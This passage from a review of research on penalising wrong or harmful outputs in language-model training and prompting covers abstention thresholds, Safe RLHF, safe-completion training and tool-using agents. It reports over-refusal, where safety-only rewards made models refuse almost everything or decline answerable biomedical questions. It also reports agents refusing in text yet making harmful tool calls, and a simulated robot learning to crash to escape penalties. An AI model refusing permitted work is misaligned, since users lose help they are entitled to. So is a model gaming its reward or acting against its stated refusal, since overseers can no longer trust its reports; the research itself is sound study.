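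Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained in this way with their own models on the same MATH problems. They counted that model's answer only if its stated confidence was at least t, the threshold for each penalty. The last column shows how many more points the models trained with a penalty scored per 100 problems.

| L | Stated confidence: correct | Stated confidence: wrong | Trained penalty: correct | Trained penalty: wrong | Difference |
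|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | +18.6 |

Rewarding accurate confidence barely changed how many problems the model could solve, as the row for L = 0 shows. At L = 10, the model trained this way did much worse than the one trained with the penalty, because it stated a confidence below the 91% threshold for many of its correct answers.

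The comparison probably makes stated confidence look weaker than it is. At L = 10, a cutoff of 83% instead of 91% would have raised the model's score from about 17 to 23 points and reduced the gap from 18.6 to about 12. A developer could find such a cutoff by testing several, as developers do with classifiers. RLCR also needs only one model for all penalties, while the competing results come from five separately trained models.

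### New subjects and larger models

Caution learned on one subject usually carries over to others, though not always by a useful amount. Shi and colleagues found that training on unanswerable mathematics problems also helped models recognise the limits of their knowledge on factual questions. After TruthRL training on factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave fewer wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (12.7% instead of 16.3%), and slightly more correct ones (84.6% instead of 83.0%).

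Gao and colleagues compared several rewards on subjects outside the training material, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of training in general. On GSM8K, Llama answered about 85% of questions correctly with either the right-or-wrong reward or the fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1, but its wrong answers fell from 14.8% with the first to 11.5% with the second. For Qwen, the fixed reward lowered the share of correct answers by 2.9 percentage points and left the error rate almost unchanged. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the fixed reward reduced Llama's wrong answers from 36.8% to 18.5% and its correct answers from 63.2% to 53.4%.

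Excessive caution was clearest on the biomedical questions. With the fixed reward, Llama abstained on 57.0% of them and got 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong. With KARL, it got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong, a much better score at L = 1. The fixed reward had trained the model to decline many questions in a subject where it could have answered well.

Training with a penalty for wrong answers also reduces errors in larger models, but by a smaller proportion. On CRAG, TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half in four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In two models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which made fewer errors to begin with, TruthRL cut wrong answers by about a third, to 18.2% and 17.3%. The number of correct answers hardly changed in these two models.

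After TruthRL training, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 21.0% wrong answers across four sets of questions, compared with 28.3% for GPT-5, which Wei and colleagues didn't train. But GPT-5 averaged 65.1% correct answers, while the trained model averaged 50.9%, almost the same as its 50.7% before training. The training had therefore made the model more cautious without teaching it the additional facts that GPT-5 could supply.

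## Training experiments that penalise harmful outputs

Unlike a factual error such as a wrong birthday, a harmful output can also be a good answer to the question. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Judged by what the user asked for, a detailed reply is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Developers therefore often grade helpfulness and harm separately, and then have to decide how to combine the two grades.

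Harm also varies in severity. A slightly too detailed reply and working instructions for a weapon may both break a developer's rules, but a grader that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives them the same penalty. A grader that checks only for harm also gives refusals full marks, so a model can score perfectly by refusing every request. In most of the experiments on factual questions, by contrast, an abstention scored lower than a correct answer.

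### Choosing a fixed penalty

The simplest way to combine the grades is to subtract a multiple of the harm score, C, from the helpfulness score, R:

training score = R − λC.

The developer chooses the penalty weight λ before training. In Safe RLHF, the score C is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. As an example with invented scores, suppose a user asks the reference service which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the model could reply in one of three ways.

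| Response | R | C | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chemical detail | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 2 | −6 |
| General safety advice | 3 | −1 | 3.1 | 4 | 8 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0.3 | 3 | 15 |

The safety advice scores highest only when λ is between 1/3 and 1.5. Above 1.5, refusing scores higher, even though the advice is already harmless, because the formula still rewards extra safety.

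One remedy is to apply the penalty only when C is positive, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes. The advice then scores 3 and the refusal 0 at every λ, and the advice is the best response at any λ above 0.5. This works less well if the grader is unpredictable. If the advice has a 10% chance of getting a harm score of 2, its average score is 3 − 0.2λ, so refusing scores higher once λ exceeds 15.

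### Simulated agents that stop trying

The size of a fixed penalty can greatly affect what a simulated robot learns. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes a four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot learned to collect reward but left the safe area far more than allowed. It rarely left the area when the weight was 5, but it never learned to earn any reward.

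The robot probably stopped trying for the same reason as the puzzle-solving model trained with L = 20, which gave up before it became good at the task. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports a similar problem with simulated walkers. When the collision penalty was too high, they stayed so far from the walls that they didn't enter a hallway they needed to cross.

A larger penalty can also have no measurable effect. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot lost 0.2 points for each step it spent in contact with a pillar. Raising this to 5 points didn't measurably increase its distance from the pillars or its rate of safe success. Varying the reward with the robot's distance from the pillars did help. The robot receives a contact penalty only once it has hit something, but a penalty for closeness changes as it approaches, so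 it can learn which way to move before a collision.

*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a penalty for one kind of bad behaviour could cause another. A very small penalty for abrupt acceleration made a simulated robot move up to 12% more smoothly. With a larger penalty, the robot learned to crash immediately, because crashing ended the episode and stopped penalties from accumulating.

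*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) found no penalty weight that worked well across all five simulated control tasks it tested. Weights of 1 or more usually reduced both violations and reward, but the agents still didn't reliably stay within the limit.

### A limit enforced by a multiplier

Instead of choosing λ, the developer can set a limit, b, on the average harm score. The aim is then to achieve

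the highest average R, provided that the average C is at most b.

This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning. It uses the same training score, R − λC, but the program adjusts λ, now called the multiplier, as training goes on:

1. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the graders score each response for helpfulness and harm.
2. The program updates the model's weights to make responses with a high R − λC more likely.
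3. The program raises λ if the average harm score is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below.

Safe RLHF changes the multiplier by this rule, in which α sets the speed of adjustment:

new λ = λ × e^(αλ(average C − b)).

In their last round of training, Dai and colleagues started λ at 1 and set α = 0.04 and b = −3, so the average response had to score well on the harmless side of zero. The table applies these settings to three invented averages.

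| Update | Average C | Distance from the limit | New λ | Weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 above | 1.08 | 52% |
| 2 | −2 | 1 above | 1.13 | 53% |
| 3 | −5 | 2 below | 1.03 | 51% |

In the first update, the exponent is 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and e^0.08 is 1.08. The multiplier rises again in the second update because the average is still above the limit, and falls in the third because the model has become safer than required. The last column is λ/(1 + λ). Safe RLHF divides each update by 1 + λ, so a higher multiplier puts more of the weight on avoiding harm without making the whole update larger.

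The multiplier λ rises when the model exceeds the limit b and falls when the model is below it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that λ changes before the model has fully adapted to its previous value, so λ can drift away from its best value. The developer still has to choose b. If the model can't meet the limit, λ keeps rising and the method in effect becomes a very large fixed penalty.

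A limit on the average harm score also allows some very harmful responses. Nine responses scoring −5 and one scoring +12 average −3.3, which satisfies a limit of −3. Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on average harm, and adds a requirement to meet the limit with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model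 generates text.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open model trained to follow instructions, through three rounds of training. In each round, crowdworkers checked the model's responses for 14 kinds of harm and ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used these judgements to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. From the second round on, they also looked for prompts that still led to harmful responses and added them to the training set.

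The share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Helpfulness also rose, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse. Human evaluators compared responses in pairs, and the final model's helpfulness rating was 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca's. By the usual Elo formula, evaluators would find its response more helpful than Alpaca's about 89% of the time.

The penalty can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the model was also trained on three rounds of new data. Dai and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect better by comparing the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more made the model more harmless but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, which don't include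 a separate rate of over-refusal.

Judging helpfulness and safety separately also seems to have helped. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall ranking instead. Training on the overall ranking made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

A penalty applies only to harm that the grader detects, and the harm model in the last round classified about 86% of test responses correctly.

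### Safety by refusing almost everything

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two rewards for training Qwen3-4B, a small language model. One ignored helpfulness and gave 1 point for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The other used a helpfulness score, but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals.

The table shows results on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The model answered without reasoning first, and two other models judged safety. The last column comes from Arena-Hard-v2, a test of general requests.

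| Reward | Unsafe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Unsafe, judged by WildGuard | Refused | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.5% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety only | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness and fewer refusals | 13.5% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

With the safety-only reward, the model gave almost no unsafe responses because it refused almost everything. With the combined reward, it gave more unsafe responses than with the safety-only reward, but it refused less often than before training and did slightly better on general requests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't specify whether the refusal rate covers the harmful prompts, the harmless ones or both, so the rate isn't a reliable measure of over-refusal.

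The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. For the model trained with the combined reward, one judge flagged seven times as many unsafe responses as the other. The training also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

The combined reward favoured answering even when the risk of an unsafe verdict was fairly high. If a helpful answer scores 0 when it is safe and −10 when it isn't, and a refusal scores −5, then answering has the higher expected score as long as the chance of an unsafe verdict is below 50%. A developer could widen the gap between the two penalties to reduce unsafe responses, but should expect more refusals.

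The training set excluded prompts whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, so the prompts on which the model always failed did not directly influence its training.

### Reducing both kinds of mistake

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce both unsafe responses and over-refusal. One model drafts an answer to the user, and a second model checks it. If the draft is unsafe or refuses a harmless request, the second model explains the problem and the first rewrites the draft. In training, the first model earns a point only if its response avoids both mistakes, so refusing a harmless request loses it as much reward as giving an unsafe answer.

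Unsafe responses fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. Over-refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues also report that the model kept its general abilities, even though the training included no separate helpfulness data.

Some of this improvement came from extra computation on each response, because the second model also runs when people use the system. Even before the training, the two models together made fewer mistakes of both kinds, though the checker intervened too often. A filter that only blocks unsafe drafts also reduced unsafe responses but increased over-refusal. As with the tumour detector, reducing both kinds of error required better discrimination.

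Training a model on examples of refusals can cause over-refusal, even without a numerical penalty. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained models on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute refusals of innocent requests to the cues that models learn. Harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and training can link these to refusal too. The model then refuses innocent requests that contain them.

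The balance of rewards during training also affects over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained to give a safe final answer even after harmful reasoning. Its answers became safe early in training, but a separate reward for the content of its reasoning kept changing the model. Harmful and harmless prompts shared one limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, and over-refusal got worse.

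*SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and rewards it for checking whether a request is safe, concluding that it is, and then giving a useful answer. This encourages the model to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, which a penalty for harm alone doesn't do.

### Scaling the penalty with severity

OpenAI uses a method called safe-completion training, which reduces an answer's reward in line with the severity of its violation. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the formula as

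reward = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully compliant response has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. The following scores for the question about household chemicals are invented.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
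| Full chemical detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General safety advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The reward can also be written as helpfulness, h, minus a penalty of h(1 − s). The penalty grows with the severity of the violation but never exceeds h, so the worst answer scores zero, only slightly less than a bare refusal.

Such a reward alone doesn't make a model very cautious. Suppose the grader might treat a full answer as either completely safe or a severe violation. The full answer's average reward equals its chance of being judged safe, so it beats the general advice whenever that chance is above 60%. A penalty of L = 1.5 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trains the model on examples of when to answer fully, when to give only general guidance and when to refuse.

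Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One had refusal training, and the other had safe-completion training. They also compared OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Outside reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour from real ChatGPT use.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
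|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, because those two models also differ in design, data and general ability. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety modestly and helpfulness by a large amount. It also cut by a third the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

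OpenAI had changed its policy to allow general information about wrongdoing, which could have improved the scores from its automatic graders. But the reviewers hadn't seen the policy, so their ratings are a useful check on those scores.

The automatic graders assessed about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Responses to malicious requests about illegal behaviour became slightly less safe, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

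Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply that adds safety information 2. Helpfulness on harmless prompts rose only slightly, and the paper doesn't give a separate over-refusal rate.

The severity of failures fell more clearly than their number. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were about equally safe. Among the production models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could do moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

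Independent tests are less encouraging. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text. The GPT-5 models produced safe completions more often than any others, but on average only 7.9% of the time. GPT-5-Nano scored highest, at 12.9%, but was the most affected by small changes to the test. The remaining responses were not necessarily harmful, because these figures count only responses that took the preferred middle course.

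*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) allows a more direct test of the method. It contains harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of roughly the same task, so researchers can check whether a model adjusts its help to the user's apparent purpose.

### Unfamiliar requests

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how models respond to requests unlike those used in training. The Qwen3-4B experiment, for instance, took its training and test prompts from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues' tests on five sets of prompts are stronger evidence that a reduction in harm can carry over to new prompts, although they also used their second model to catch mistakes.

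The cues that Xue and colleagues describe could make transfer unreliable, because a model that has learned to react to particular wording may refuse harmless requests that contain it and answer harmful ones that don't. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 refused one version of a technical question about pyrotechnics but fully answered another that asked for the same information. They based safe-completion training on the content of the answer rather than the request, so the model's behaviour should depend less on how the user words the request.

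### Agents that use tools

Many language models now act as agents, using tools to search, send messages or run programs. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation may still carry out harmful actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes refused an unsafe request in text but carried it out when they had a tool. This happened with up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in conversation.

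In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe tool calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the call instead of making it safe. A weaker tendency to refuse therefore explains only part of the problem.

A model can refuse a request in writing and still make a harmful tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A reward based only on the written reply would count those responses as safe.

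Training on written refusals can still reduce harmful tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* also reports a small trial in which three models learned from example refusals that contained no tool calls. On 296 kinds of harmful behaviour not used in training, harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The models kept the harmless behaviour that the researchers tested.

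Each of these results comes from a single training run, and other runs were inconclusive. The models learned from examples instead of a numerical penalty, so the trial doesn't show how the size of a penalty affects tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* calls for a direct comparison of models taught to refuse in writing, models taught to avoid harmful tool calls and models taught both, with equal amounts of training for each.

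## Experiments that tell a trained model what errors cost

A developer who penalises errors in training has to retrain the model whenever the penalty changes. Stating the penalty in the prompt avoids this. The company with the reference service could state a higher penalty for questions about lifts than for questions about acronyms. But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has to turn the stated penalty into a decision by itself.

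### What a stated penalty calls for

*Honesty over Accuracy* tested such prompts on already trained models before training any of its own. One prompt instructed the model to maximise its expected reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer.

A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining scores zero. With L = 100, the model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above 100/101, or about 99%. If it answered 100 problems and got 96 right, it would score −304, whereas declining them all would score zero. With L = 1, the same answers would score 92, and answering everything would be a good policy.

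Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, sets out three conditions for doing well under such a rule. The model must be allowed to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. An abstention rate alone can't show which condition a model fails to meet.

The third condition has a testable consequence. If a model's estimates don't depend on the stated threshold, raising the threshold can turn answers into abstentions but never the reverse. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% and answers it at 90% isn't following the rule.

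### Two tests with almost no response

*Honesty over Accuracy* covers 11 models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 4 model, Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B, and Kimi K2. Each model received every question without a penalty and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. Every version of the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply.

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. On the 1,273 medical questions of MedQA, the models didn't abstain once in about 70,000 responses, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model. A model that always answers and is wrong 6% of the time scores lower than one that always abstains once the penalty L exceeds about 16. For a model that is wrong 36% of the time, the threshold is about 1.8. At L = 25, all 11 models would have scored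 higher by declining every medical question.

Some models did abstain more on GPQA, whose science questions were much harder. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% with L = 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The higher rates were still far too low for a threshold of 99%, since the best model got only 74% of these questions right.

Two transcripts show models discussing the penalty and then deciding badly. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out that a problem about two salaries was ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point penalty, wrote that declining was safest, and then answered $99,076.92. The researchers counted this as wrong, although it is the correct total if both salaries rise by 40%. At L = 25, DeepSeek-R1 questioned the wording of a problem about kittens that only required adding 7, 21 and 12, went over it again and abstained.

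Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. Their test, RiskEval, states penalties from 0.1 to 100 and compares each decision with the one that the model's own stated confidence would justify. They report results for ten models on HLE, a collection of extremely hard questions:

- GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini
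- Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 3n
- DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without reasoning
- Llama 4 Maverick and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next

RiskEval measures the loss from a bad decision as regret. Suppose a model states a confidence of 80% and answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 100. At that confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2 points. Abstaining scores zero, so the regret is 19.2. Dividing regret by 1 + L makes it comparable across penalties. Here the result is 0.19, the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold for answering. If the decision matches the stated confidence, the regret is zero.

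The models answered nearly every question at every penalty. On HLE and GPQA, regret generally rose with the penalty, because the threshold for answering rose while the models' behaviour hardly changed. Wang and colleagues then told the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this also made almost no difference.

Regret is an imperfect measure of reliability because an overconfident model can look consistent. At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models, 0.025. Its average stated confidence was 94%, and given that confidence, its decisions to answer nearly always seemed justified or close to it. But its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 82 percentage points. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret, 0.368, partly because its average stated confidence was much lower, at 51%.

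On HLE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 47 points for each of the ten models. Much of the uncertainty was therefore missing from the stated confidence, so the conclusion that models detect their uncertainty but fail to act on it describes only part of the problem on this test.

### Models that respond in part

In tests on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the threshold directly and described it as a reward for abstaining. At t = 75%, for example, an abstention counted as 75% correct. The response was clearer, with all four models abstaining more as the threshold rose.

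They still didn't abstain enough. The table converts their scores, which Moon reprints, into points per 100 questions. Constant abstention would score zero.

| Model | t = 75% (L = 3) | t = 90% (L = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 | −150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 | −101 |
| Grok 4 | −17 | −119 |
| GPT-5 | −31 | −134 |

At L = 9, a score of −150 requires at least 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, and a score of −101 requires at least 11. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above 90% would score above zero. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, but a model could get the same scores if it estimated its chance of being right accurately and ignored the threshold.

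Moon cites two other experiments that also found a partial response. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. In work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Yet GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, which suggests that mentioning any threshold made it cautious.

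The newest closed models in these experiments are from the GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation. The experiments didn't include Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon, which scored higher on the factual leaderboards of late 2026. Those two models may follow a stated penalty more closely, but their leaderboard scores don't establish that because each test uses one fixed scoring rule.

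### The option matters more than the number

Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment used four open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of training, for a total of 12 versions with 3 to 8 billion weights. They answered 500 short factual questions under the rule that Kalai and colleagues used, at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Half of the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

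The table shows abstention rates averaged across the 12 versions, along with rates for the released versions of two of the models and for two larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Model | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | Line, no rule | Line, 50% | Line, 75% | Line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
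| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

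Abstention rates for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 moved by only about 3 points, even though they had plenty of room to rise, unlike a rate already at 93%. The 12 versions also reversed some decisions in a way that can't be explained if each model's estimate of its chance of being right stayed fixed. Over five thresholds and without the extra line, they switched from abstaining to answering as the threshold rose on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the number in the prompt could have changed the model's estimate.

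Other changes in wording also had larger effects than the threshold. When Moon stated the 75% rule as a penalty of 3 points, average abstention was 24%. Two paraphrases of the rule gave 35% and 10%. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer, with no threshold, gave 55%.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also found that permission to abstain could have a large and unpredictable effect. When they told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, while GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

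Their own prompt, I-CALM, asks for a confidence level, states payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and lists principles such as truthfulness, humility and responsibility for the consequences of one's words. With these payoffs, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 70%, which is equivalent to L = 2.3. The table applies the payoffs to GPT-5 mini's results, per 100 questions.

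| Prompt | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97 | 45 | 52 | −5 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29 | 23 | 6 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 20 | 34 |
| Constant abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Compared with the question alone, I-CALM prevented 32 errors and lost 9 correct answers, so the model abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But it was right on only 64.5% of the questions it answered, below the 70% needed to break even under the payoffs, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The prompt that simply permitted abstention scored best, even though it didn't mention the payoffs. GPT-5 mini happened to abstain enough under that prompt for a 70% threshold, but Llama's response to the same permission would have been useless at almost any penalty.

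Of the three elements, the reward for abstaining most influenced when models answered. Asking for confidence prevented indiscriminate abstention, and the principles made abstentions slightly better targeted. Rewarding abstention and penalising errors are interchangeable in decision theory, but Moon summarises *I-CALM* as finding that the models were much more sensitive to the reward than to the penalty. Moon reads the detailed results as showing that the presence of a reward mattered more than its size.

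These findings explain some of the conflict between the experiments. RiskEval and the test of 11 models gave zero points for abstaining, while Kalai and colleagues offered explicit credit for it, so it is unsurprising that overall abstention levels differed. But wording can't explain why Kalai and colleagues' four models abstained more and more when only the number in the prompt changed. In a small additional test, they found that stating a penalty instead of a reward made little difference. Those four models probably respond somewhat to the threshold, unlike the small models that Moon tested with nearly the same prompt.

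The number of abstentions also depends on how researchers identify them. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted some evasive replies as abstentions even if the tested model never explicitly declined to answer. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all the abstentions without the extra line were of this kind. A program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost none.

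### Estimating the odds and applying the threshold

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. Moon tested this by giving the model an estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", followed by the rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain.

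A model with a 70% chance of being correct should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. Moon's measure is 1 for a model that switches in this way and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 small versions averaged 0.037. The released OLMo 3 behaved as if its threshold were 55%, 64% and 68% when the stated threshold was 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. The threshold it acted on rose with the stated one, but far too little, and its choices changed gradually with the supplied probability instead of switching at a clear point.

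OLMo 3 relied mostly on the probability in the prompt, so its weak response suggests that it had trouble applying the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the supplied probability, which makes their results harder to interpret.

The models followed the rule better when they had to decide about an unspecified quiz answer than when the prompt included a real question and their own answer. The average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51.

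A model that does well when given a probability may not do well without one. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had among the best results on real questions when the probability was supplied, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but they barely changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers.

The estimates are often poor too. OLMo 3 stated a confidence of at least 90% on 93% of the questions, although the 12 versions got only 35% to 61% right when they had to answer. Asking less directly works better. Moon showed each model its answer in a new conversation, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read the probability that the model gave to "true". This probability was usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. In the released OLMo 3, a randomly chosen correct answer scored above a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time, so the probability contained useful information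 that was mostly missing from the model's stated confidence.

### Whether stated stakes improve the answers

In decision theory, a penalty can also reduce errors by making extra work worthwhile. At L = 100, a check that raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point raises the expected score by about one point, which is what a correct answer earns. If telling models that the stakes are high led them to do useful extra work, their accuracy should rise even when they don't abstain.

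Accuracy didn't rise noticeably in either of the large tests. Wang and colleagues found that it hardly changed between penalties of 0.1 and 100. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, accuracy on school mathematics and medical questions was mostly stable, and for some reasoning models it fell at higher penalties. Extra work could have helped with the mathematics, since checking a calculation requires no new facts. However, most of the 11 models already got over 85% of those problems right, and the researchers capped each response at 4,096 tokens, so the test left limited room for improvement.

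A model that reasons at length isn't necessarily better at following the threshold. Moon gave 100 questions to OLMo 3 Think, a version trained to reason before it answers. It abstained on 35% of questions at a threshold of 75% and on 38% at a threshold of 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the 90% threshold, it scored −198 points per 100 questions. About a fifth of its replies ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and Moon counted these as abstentions, so it deliberately abstained less often than these percentages suggest.

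### Applying the threshold outside the model

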